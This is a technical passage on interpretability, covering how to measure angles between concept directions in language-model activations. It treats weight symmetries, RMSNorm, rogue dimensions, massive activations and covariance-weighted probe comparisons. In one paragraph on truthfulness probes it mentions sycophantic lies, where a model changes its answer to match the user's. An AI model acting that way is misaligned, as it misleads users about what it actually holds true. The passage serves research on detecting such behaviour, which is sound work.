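The middle row applies when the inner product is fixed. If we instead recompute Σ after each change of coordinates, the cancellations above show that no invertible map changes the angles under the matching covariance metric. This agrees with the first row, because the cosines of the principal angles between readout subspaces under Σ are the canonical correlations between their scores.

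The audit matters because different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. If a quantity changes when we switch between such sets, Yao and colleagues classify it as a property of the particular weights and the training run that produced them, not of the model's function.

Angles between queries or between keys fail this test. An attention head multiplies each token's activation by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and by W_K to get a key k. The product q'k determines how much one token draws on another. For any invertible matrix Λ, we can replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ^(−T)W_K without changing any product q'k, but this can change the angles between keys almost arbitrarily.

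Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in q and k by an amount that depends on the token's position. In these models, Λ can only rotate and scale each pair separately, but that can still change the angles between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are orthogonal. If we multiply the first pair of coordinates by 10 in every key and divide it by 10 in every query, the model's output stays the same, but the angle between these two keys falls to 11.4 degrees.

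This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues propose replacing the cosine with the distance

(k₁ − k₂)'Ω(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qq' over the queries. It equals the mean squared change in q'k when one key replaces the other, and Λ cancels out of it. A key acts as a readout of queries, so this is the covariance rule for readouts again, except that Ω doesn't subtract the mean query.

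Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q doesn't change the span of its rows, so it doesn't change the angles between the subspaces of the residual stream that different heads read from. The earlier comparison of attention heads with the projection kernel therefore passes the test.

### What a study should state

Yao and colleagues recommend that researchers state what kind of object they compare, how they obtained it, what they conclude, and where in the network they took the activations. They also advise checking all stages of an analysis together, because one stage can introduce a metric that a later stage appears not to use.

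Class-mean differences require no inner product, but principal component analysis does, because it ranks directions by their Euclidean variance. Sharma and colleagues used the top two principal components of activation differences as their subspaces. After a general linear change of coordinates, the top two components could span a plane other than the transformed original. Their analysis would therefore still depend on the dot product even if the angles were computed under Σ⁻¹. Sparse autoencoders also depend on it, because their training loss measures reconstruction error by Euclidean length. Under a change of coordinates, their decoder vectors transform like activation directions and their encoder weights like readouts, so the two need different metrics.

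Choosing a subspace's dimension can make an analysis depend even on the individual coordinate axes. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested parallel analysis, which keeps a principal component if its variance exceeds the variance that remains after shuffling each coordinate separately. A rotation preserves the components' variances but changes the variances after shuffling. In a control that held the components' variances exactly fixed, the number of components kept changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages of text. Using this method to choose the dimensions of concept subspaces could therefore give different numbers of principal angles for networks that compute the same function.

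### Are the coordinates arbitrary?

If every layer's activations could undergo any invertible change of coordinates without affecting the model's outputs, no Euclidean angle could describe the model's function. Cain tested two small networks, one for digits and one for photographs, that do allow any such change at the layer feeding their final linear classifier. Multiplying that layer's activations by an invertible matrix D, and the next weights by the inverse of D, changed the cosines but none of the predictions.

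The nearest neighbours also changed. In both networks, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of shared members divided by the number in either list) of 0.72, which corresponds to keeping about eight neighbours in ten. Cain also varied D in the photograph classifier. When D's largest singular value was 20 times its smallest, the average cosine shifted by 0.08 and the closest neighbour changed for 37% of images. The cosines and neighbours did not change when D was a rotation.

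The predictions had to stay the same algebraically, but the sizes of the shifts depend on the D that Cain chose. D has a condition number of 20, so M = D'D has a condition number of 400, which could shrink a right angle to 5.7 degrees in the worst case. Typical pairs stayed far from this limit. Cain acknowledges that residual connections and normalisation may restrict the choice of coordinates in transformers.

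### What RMSNorm allows

In Llama, Qwen and many other language models, RMSNorm supplies that restriction. Before a layer uses the residual stream, RMSNorm divides h by its root mean square, ‖h‖/√d, where ‖h‖ is the Euclidean length. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and the layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix. If we combine the gains and the weights into one matrix V, the layer starts by computing

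√d · Vh/‖h‖.

Now rewrite h as Ah and V as VA⁻¹. The two matrices cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, and the layer computes √d · Vh/‖Ah‖. To leave the function unchanged, ‖Ah‖ must be a fixed multiple of ‖h‖ for every h, because no fixed matrix can undo a factor that varies from one activation to the next. The matrices with this property are the rotations and reflections, multiplied by any constant. (The constant cancels too, because the normalisation divides it out.)

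Each layer adds its output to h, so all layers must use the same A. To rotate the residual stream, every matrix that writes to it needs the rotation, and every matrix that reads from it needs the inverse (*ARO*, 2026). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds uniform scaling. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are exactly the changes that preserve principal angles in the audit by Yao and colleagues. Euclidean angles in a residual stream with RMSNorm therefore pass the test, unlike angles between keys.

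Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this invariance on a 200-million-parameter model that used a version of RMSNorm with a single gain. They multiplied a random rotation into all the weights, and the change in loss was tiny compared with the differences between random seeds.

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of h's entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Karasan therefore allows only rotations that keep this direction fixed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied after the subtraction, with the remaining terms absorbed into neighbouring layers. Because the subtraction removes the component of h along (1, 1, …, 1) before h reaches the layers, a researcher who wants a Euclidean angle in such a model should first center each activation direction by subtracting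 the mean of its entries.

### Gains and preferred axes

The case for Euclidean angles still holds even though the learned gains stretch the axes by different amounts, because we can absorb the gains into the neighbouring weights, as we did with V. This allows every rotation, and it changes how we store the model but not h or what the model computes. If we instead keep the gains as separate numbers, one for each coordinate, we can usually only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, as Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. Two coordinates could mix only if they had equal gains at every normalisation in the network, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

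The gains affect where to measure. RMSNorm computes the length of h before it applies them, so the symmetry argument supports using the dot product on the raw residual stream. Measuring after the gains is equivalent to using a diagonal M whose entries are the squared gains. If the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2, the condition number of M would be 16, and a right angle could shrink to 28 degrees. M would also differ between layers, because each layer has its own gains.

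Trained models have preferred axes even though their functions don't require any. Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model sometimes took extreme values. After ruling out LayerNorm and largely ruling out rounding error, they suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-parameter model separately with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for normally distributed values and large when a few values are extreme, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent.

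*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam can also change what a model learns. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but with Adam they stopped being equivalent at the first step, and the products W_Q'W_K that determine attention ended up 56% apart.

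Rotating a finished model spreads its extreme values over many coordinates but leaves every dot product, and so every Euclidean angle, unchanged. The preferred axes still matter because a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate the dot product, and writing the vectors in other axes doesn't remove that effect.

### How much standing this gives the Euclidean metric

The dot product is the only fixed inner product, up to scale, that passes the symmetry test in a residual stream with RMSNorm. A rotation Q turns a metric M into QMQ', and only multiples of the identity stay the same under every Q. But metrics recomputed from the activations or weights, such as the covariance Σ and its inverse, also pass because they rotate with the model. The architecture therefore rules out other fixed metrics, but it gives no reason to prefer the dot product over the covariance-based metrics or the reverse.

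Similar Euclidean geometry in separate training runs would be further evidence in its favour. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine runs of the small language model Pythia-70m that started from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run failed on another. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two runs' activations, the share of variance the autoencoder explained came within 0.025 of its value on the original run. Since rotations preserve angles, this suggests the runs had similar Euclidean geometry.

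However, explained variance mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, so it is weak evidence about angles in the rest of the space. McCann also reports that the best-matching decoder vectors from different runs had an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave these vectors nearly orthogonal, so the high cosine is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the runs differ by such a rotation.

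Although RMSNorm uses Euclidean length, the angle between two displacements may not reflect how differently they affect later layers. For a small displacement v, the normalisation removes the component of v along h and divides the rest by ‖h‖. The dot product describes this step, but the weights then stretch some directions and discard others, and RMSNorm does not tie their effect to Euclidean length. If every later layer used only the sum of two coordinates, equal displacements along either one would have the same effect, apart from their influence on the normalisation, even though they are 90 degrees apart.

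For activation directions in a residual stream with RMSNorm, the Euclidean angle is a well-defined property of the model and a reasonable default to report. The case for using it is weaker for readouts, whose weights also depend on the distractors they cancel, and there is no case for using it with queries and keys.

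## Checking the activations for anisotropy and dominant dimensions

A Euclidean angle can be a well-defined property of a model and still depend on only a few coordinates, so it is worth examining the activations before choosing a metric.

Researchers use the word anisotropy for two problems. One is a mean activation far from the origin, which makes all activations point in roughly the same direction. The other is unequal variance, meaning that activations spread out much more along some directions than others. The first cancels out in most comparisons of concept subspaces, but the second does not.

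### A distant mean and unequal variance

Let μ be the mean activation and tr Σ the total variance, summed over all coordinates. Two independent activations have an expected dot product of ‖μ‖², and each has an expected squared length of ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. A typical cosine between random activations is therefore about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ),

which approaches 1 when the mean is long compared with the spread. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, use anisotropy in this sense. They found high average cosines in at least some layers of nearly every transformer they tested, including models of speech and images. In several models, GPT-2 among them, layers with a longer mean did not reliably have higher cosines. The formula suggests one reason, since a layer with a longer mean can also have a larger spread.

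High cosines between raw activations make comparisons unreliable because the informative differences are tiny. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how twelve models arrange emotion concepts, using a table of cosine-based distances for each model. The table for the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven, including its instruction-tuned version's. The paper attributes this to extreme anisotropy, which left mostly noise in the table.

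A difference between class means does not have this problem, because μ cancels.

Unequal variance remains after the subtraction. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, and we estimate each class mean from 200 examples. The difference between the two means then has a typical error of 10 in that coordinate. Suppose also that two concepts have true displacements of length 5, orthogonal to each other and to that coordinate. If each estimated displacement has an error of 10 in that coordinate, and we ignore errors in the others, the cosine between the estimated directions has absolute value 100/125, so the angle is 37 degrees instead of 90.

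A dominant dimension affects subspaces built from principal components the most, because the method selects directions by their variance. Suppose one coordinate has variance 100 and each concept contributes variance 20 along its own direction. The first principal component for every concept is then the high-variance coordinate. If each subspace has two components, the subspaces for two unrelated concepts will have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees. Their average squared cosine will be 0.5, entirely because they share that coordinate.

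| How the study estimates the subspace | Distant mean | Unequal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Span of raw activations or raw class means | Exposed | Exposed |
| Difference between class means | Cancels | Exposed |
| Principal components of activations | Cancels after centering | Most exposed |
| Principal components of paired differences | Cancels within each pair | Most exposed |
| Sparse autoencoder decoder vectors | A learned offset can absorb it | Exposed through the training loss |
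| Linear probe weights | An intercept absorbs it | Weights tend to move to low-variance coordinates |

If each paired difference is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it, the average difference estimates the concept direction. Centering the differences before principal component analysis would subtract this average and discard that estimate.

### Rogue dimensions in older models

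Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced high cosines to individual coordinates, which they named rogue dimensions. They studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 coordinates per activation. They split the cosine of two activations u and v into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.0% and 99.6% of the expected cosine. In the last layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460.

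A large but constant coordinate would raise all cosines by similar amounts and barely change which pairs look most alike. To distinguish this case from unequal variance, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines, recomputed them and correlated the results with the originals. In layer 11 of BERT, r² was 0.046, so cosines from the other 767 coordinates explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, r² was 0.82 after removing one coordinate and 0.23 after removing three. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, r² stayed above 0.98 even after removing five.

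They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and rogue dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones, but they still affected predictions far less than their influence on the cosine would suggest. Many of them responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text, so comparing concepts in these layers with the dot product would largely have measured punctuation and position.

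### How newer models compare

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports how many principal components account for a given share of the variance in more recent models. The table shows the results for the middle layer.

| Model | Coordinates | Components for 50% | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
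| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 |

The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Dominance also varies between layers of the same model. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it takes 452 components to explain 90% of the variance.

Part of the contrast between models probably comes from which tokens were sampled. In many models, the token in the first position has an enormous activation, whatever the token is. Li and Subramani took activations at nouns, verbs and adjectives, some of which open their sentences. Those opening words are in the first position in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, but not in Llama, whose tokenizer normally puts a start marker before the text.

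*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) included the first position, and with it Llama 3 8B looked as compressed as the other models. The paper also proves that one long activation is enough to cause this. If the rows of a matrix X are the activations of a text, starting with x₀, then the largest squared singular value of X is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over unit vectors v. Choosing v along x₀ makes ‖Xv‖² equal to ‖x₀‖² plus the squared components of the other activations along x₀, so the maximum is at least ‖x₀‖². If x₀ is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 other activations, one direction therefore holds at least 99.9% of the total squared length. Subtracting the mean barely helps, because x₀ is still far from all the others.

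They confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the feed-forward output that makes the first activation so long. The entropy of the squared singular values, which is close to zero when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A rogue dimension can arise from an outlier dimension, which is a coordinate with extreme values on most inputs, or from a massive activation, which is an extreme value on only a few tokens.

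*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard criterion, which counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) counts a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median falls in the top 1% of all activation magnitudes in the layer. The paper reports between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layers of eight models, but no massive activations there.

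Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations form in Llama and Qwen models. In one or two early feed-forward blocks, the output grows with the square of the input's component along a particular trigger direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text, which moves it towards the trigger direction. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation in the first position. Full stops and newlines can produce massive activations in a similar way. The extreme values stay in the residual stream until blocks near the end of the network add values of the opposite sign.

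After normalisation, these tokens give the next layer nearly identical inputs. Attention heads can attend to them by default when no other token is relevant, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the direction of the massive activation in Qwen3-4B stays almost the same across inputs and later layers.

The affected coordinates depend on the training run. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and found that the runs shared none of their top three coordinates. In the standard run, the top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. A list of coordinates to remove therefore applies only to the exact model it came from.

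Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation and cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 or less, with no loss in prediction quality. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave small models a separate channel for their final output. If massive activations were only a side effect of sharing one stream, this should have made them unnecessary. Massive activations still formed in the new channel. However, normalising the queries and keys shrank them just as much, at about the same prediction quality. The two results are compatible if models readily develop massive activations but can learn to work without them.

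When measuring angles, it matters whether massive activations carry information that differs between inputs. Owen and colleagues tested this using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Setting the massive activations of Llama-2-7B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.13. The model depends on these values being large, but not on how they vary. A constant can't distinguish one concept from another, so a researcher loses little by leaving the affected tokens out of the sample.

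This argument does not carry over to the outlier dimensions in the last layer. When Macocco and colleagues set them to zero, next-word accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12b, and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In Gemma-9b and OPT-13b, however, zeroing the outlier dimensions made almost no difference.

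In most of the models, the outlier dimensions favour frequent words. When the researchers kept only these dimensions, the models mostly predicted words such as "the" and "in". In Pythia-12b, the 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the scores of their favoured words as the other 5,084 dimensions together. When a rarer word is appropriate, the other dimensions can outweigh the outliers.

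Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its constant part and its variation, so the loss of accuracy alone doesn't show that the variation matters. But many of the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12b rose or fell with the frequency of the word the model was about to predict, so at least some of their variation carries information, unlike the variation in massive activations.

### Finding the coordinates behind an angle

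The first check is to plot the mean and variance of every coordinate, using the same layer and tokens that went into the concept subspaces. A coordinate with a large mean and ordinary variance is harmless for class-mean differences, but one with a large variance is not. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) summarizes the mean with two numbers, the average cosine between random pairs of activations and the length of the mean activation divided by the average activation length. If all activations are equally long, the first number is on average the square of the second.

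Neither number measures unequal variance. If one coordinate has a mean of zero and a huge variance, most random pairs have a cosine near 1 or −1, but the average cosine is close to zero. A dominant direction spread over many coordinates may not be visible in the plot, so the share of variance in the first few principal components is also worth checking.

**2. The next step is to drop the first token's activation from the sample and repeat the check.** If the dominant coordinate disappears, it came from massive activations, and the simplest remedy is to leave those tokens' activations out. If it remains, it is probably an outlier dimension. The start marker itself should stay in the input, because Owen and colleagues found that every Gemma model they tested predicted text worse without the marker.

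Other tokens may need the same treatment. Owen and colleagues found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models. Using only the last token of each prompt, as Sharma and colleagues did, avoids the first position, but that last token could still be affected if it is a full stop or newline.

**3. Compute each coordinate's share of the overlap.** Let the columns of Q_S and Q_T be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces under the dot product. The matrices P_S = Q_SQ_S' and P_T = Q_TQ_T' project onto the subspaces. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q_S'Q_T, so the sum of their squares is

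tr(Q_S'Q_T Q_T'Q_S) = tr(P_SP_T).

The trace of P_SP_T is the sum of its diagonal entries, so the i-th entry is coordinate i's contribution, and dividing it by the trace gives that coordinate's share. For two lines, this is the same share that Timkey and van Schijndel computed for two activations. The contributions can be calculated without storing a d-by-d matrix by multiplying Q_S(Q_S'Q_T) by Q_T entry by entry and adding up each row.

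In the five-dimensional example from earlier, S is the span of (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and T is the span of (3, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The diagonal of P_SP_T is (0.81, 0, 0, 0.5, 0), which sums to 1.31, and the first coordinate contributes 62% of that sum.

In a real model with no dominant coordinates, the shares would be spread over thousands of coordinates. Contributions can be negative, because a coordinate can reduce the measured similarity between two subspaces. When the total is close to zero, the shares become unstable, and the raw contributions are more informative.

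**4. A researcher can remove the top coordinates and recompute the angles.** In the example, removing the first coordinate changes the angles from 25.8 and 45 degrees to 45 and 90 degrees. Removing the same number of random coordinates gives a baseline. With many pairs of concepts, a researcher can also correlate the overlaps before removal with those after it, as Timkey and van Schijndel did with cosines.

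A coordinate can strongly affect the angle between two subspaces without contributing to their overlap. For example, the lines along (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are 71.6 degrees apart. The first coordinate contributes nothing to their overlap because it is zero in the second vector, but removing it makes the lines identical. Checking the diagonals of P_S and P_T separately catches such cases. The i-th entry of each diagonal measures how much of coordinate i's axis lies in that subspace, from 0 to 1. Here the first entries are 0.9 and 0, so the first coordinate should also go on the list for removal.

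Removing a coordinate from the activations gives the same class-mean difference as removing it from the finished direction. The choice does matter for principal components, because a dominant coordinate may account for one of the components kept. Deleting the coordinate afterwards could then leave a subspace with one dimension fewer, so the researcher should remove it from the activations and rerun the analysis.

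### Every linear remedy is a choice of metric

The usual remedies for a dominant coordinate are to delete it, to standardise all coordinates or to remove the top principal components. Each is a linear transformation D, so each is equivalent to measuring angles with M = D'D. Subtracting the mean moves the origin but does not change M.

| Remedy | M | Effect on the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
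| Delete some coordinates | The identity, with zeros on the diagonal for those coordinates | Gives it length zero |
| Standardise every coordinate | A diagonal matrix with entries 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the coordinate's standard deviation | Shrinks it but keeps it |
| Remove the top k principal components | I − VV', where the columns of V are those components | Gives it length zero |

Timkey and van Schijndel also tried replacing the entries of each activation with their ranks. This transformation is nonlinear, so it does not correspond to any M or define principal angles between the original subspaces.

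In the five-dimensional example, deleting the first coordinate is the same as removing the top component. Σ is diagonal there, so standardising is the same as using Σ⁻¹ and makes the larger angle 85.3 degrees instead of 90.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human judgements of word similarity and found that standardising the activations improved the match most consistently. Subtracting only the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates had very high variance.

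But standardising ignores correlations between coordinates, which full whitening takes into account. Suppose activations in two dimensions have variance 100 along (1, 1) and variance 1 along (1, −1). Each coordinate then has variance 50.5, so standardising divides both by the same number. No angle changes, and one direction still dominates. For the same reason, rotating a model with RMSNorm can change the standardised angles in its residual stream, so standardising fails the rotation test that the Euclidean metric passes there.

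Removing the top principal components passes the rotation test, because the components rotate with the model, but it is hard to choose how many to remove. The usual rule, d/100, would remove 15 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, although a single component holds over 90% of the variance in its middle layer. The other 14 may be ordinary content. The same rule would remove 40 components from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where no small group dominates. In the last layer of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing components did not significantly improve agreement with human judgements, however many they removed.

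Deleting a dominant dimension discards everything two concepts share along it, including any shared effect on the model's output. Suppose two concept directions in the last layer of Pythia-12b both make common words more likely, through the outlier dimensions, and otherwise have nothing in common. The angle between them is small under the dot product and 90 degrees after the outlier dimensions are deleted. Deletion hides a real similarity if the question is whether the concepts change the output in similar ways, but it removes a confounder if the question is whether they share meaning beyond word frequency. Standardising keeps the shared effect but reduces its weight according to each coordinate's variance, which may not match the coordinate's importance to the model.

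To help decide whether to delete the coordinate, researchers can replace it with its average value, rather than zero, on the tokens under study and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the predictions hardly change, deleting the coordinate removes little that the model uses. If they change a lot, a metric that gives the coordinate length zero leaves out variation that the model uses, and the study should report the angles both with and without the coordinate.

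## Weighting by activation covariance: whitened and Mahalanobis comparisons

Covariance weighting weights each direction according to how much the activations vary along it, rather than deleting dominant dimensions entirely. The metric is the activation covariance Σ for readouts, which gives high-variance directions more weight, and Σ⁻¹ for activation directions, which gives high-variance directions less weight. For single directions, researchers call the cosine under either metric a Mahalanobis cosine, after the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data.

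### Readouts: how closely two sets of scores agree

Suppose a probe for truth and a probe for politeness each score every example in a dataset. The cosine between their weight vectors under Σ is the correlation between the two lists of scores. If the correlation is 0.6, a linear prediction of one score from the other explains 36% of the variance.

For two subspaces, each spanned by several probes' weights, the cosines are canonical correlations. The largest is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of scores from the first set of probes can have with any weighted sum of scores from the second. The average squared cosine is the average share of variance explained when we recombine the smaller set's scores so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then predict each one from the other set's scores by linear regression.

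Angles measured under the activation covariance Σ depend on the dataset as well as the model. For example, two concepts might each be present in half the examples, and each might have a probe whose score equals its label. If the concepts occur independently, the probes are 90 degrees apart under Σ. If the two labels agree on 80% of examples, the correlation is 0.6 and the angle is 53.1 degrees, even though the model and the probes are the same. A small angle may therefore simply reflect how often the concepts occur together in the data. To learn about the model, a researcher needs a dataset in which the concepts vary independently.

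### Activation directions: displacement relative to spread

Under Σ⁻¹, a displacement of Euclidean length 5 has length 0.5 along a principal component with standard deviation 10, and length 5 along one with standard deviation 1. Up to scale, Σ⁻¹δ₂ is the least-squares readout of the second concept, so the inner product δ₁'Σ⁻¹δ₂ is proportional to the change in that readout's score when we add δ₁ to an activation. If two directions are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹, moving along one does not change the other's readout score. But later layers may use different readouts, so the concepts could still interact inside the model.

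Researchers used whitening to compare texts and images long before they used it to compare concepts. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces whitening from image retrieval in 2012 to sentence embeddings (one vector per sentence) in 2021. The paper also adds a small constant to the variances, because full whitening can amplify low-variance directions too much. According to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening substantially improved scores on standard tests of sentence similarity, but those tests compare individual sentences, so they provide little evidence about angles between concept directions.

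### Predicting how well a probe transfers

The best evidence for covariance weighting concerns readouts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in several domains, such as definitions, logic and fiction, and tested each probe on the other domains. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Probes transferred well between most domains but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's.

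In a linear fit, the cosine between two probes under the test data's covariance explained 98% of the variance in these AUROCs, compared with 56% for the Euclidean cosine. Most Euclidean cosines were near zero, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly, as from definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99), or poorly, as from sycophancy to definitions (0.60).

Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the many directions along which the activations hardly vary. The data had an effective dimension below 100 in an 8,192-dimensional space. A probe's weights along the remaining directions barely affect its scores, but they count fully in the dot product. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, R² was at least 0.957 with covariance weighting and at most 0.553 without it.

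Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, then tested the relation more widely, on 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on classifying gender and eight on general language tasks such as sentiment and question answering. They trained logistic-regression probes on three models, using activations averaged over the response tokens. They split each target dataset in half, using one half to estimate the covariance Σ and train a reference probe, and the other to measure the AUROC of a candidate probe trained on a different dataset. The table gives R² for the fit of AUROC against the cosine between the candidate and reference probes.

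| Task and model | Σ | Diagonal of Σ only | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.980 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
| Gender, same model and layer | 0.976 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, same model and layer | 0.936 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.530 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 19 | 0.994 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

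At layers 20, 50 and 65 of the 70-billion-parameter model, R² under Σ was 0.990, 0.963 and 0.976. The Qwen result covers only seven of the truthfulness datasets.

The middle column shows the readout counterpart of standardising each coordinate separately. This method did no better overall than the dot product, so the improvement depends on the correlations between coordinates.

### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

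Ying and colleagues derive the relation from standard results in statistics. Let δ be the difference between the two class means in the target dataset, and let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. If the classes are equally common, each class mean lies δ/2 from the overall mean, so

Σ = Σ_W + δδ'/4.

Scale the candidate probe w so that its scores have an average within-class variance of 1, which means w'Σ_Ww = 1. Then s = w'δ is the gap between the two classes' average scores, in units of the within-class standard deviation. This is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target task. The readout with the highest possible ratio is w* = Σ_W⁻¹δ, Fisher's linear discriminant, and its ratio is z = √(δ'Σ_W⁻¹δ). Since Σ_Ww* = δ and δ'w* = z², the three inner products we need are

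w'Σw = 1 + s²/4,
w*'Σw* = z²(1 + z²/4),
w'Σw* = s(1 + z²/4).

The cosine between candidate and reference under Σ is therefore

(s/z) · √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)).

As the class separation z grows, the cosine under Σ approaches s/√(4 + s²), which is the correlation between the candidate's scores and the labels. The reference's scores have a correlation of z/√(4 + z²) with the labels, the highest that any linear probe could reach. For any z, the cosine under Σ is the first correlation divided by the second.

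The AUROC also depends on s. If the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, the score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one has mean s and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero. This equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows both quantities for large z.

| s | Cosine under Σ | AUROC |
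|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, and at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Dividing their derivatives with respect to s gives the slope of that line for large z,

√2 · φ(s/√2) · (1 + s²/4)^(3/2),

where φ is the normal density. As s increases, φ falls while the last factor rises. The slope is 0.564 at s = 0, peaks at 0.629 near s = 1.4 and is still 0.587 at s = 2. Beyond that φ falls faster, and the line flattens as the AUROC approaches 1.

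For a finite z, the slope is smaller by a factor of √(1 + 4/z²). In the study, z was at least 20 for every dataset, so the difference is at most 0.5% and a single line fits all the tasks.

### When the relation breaks down

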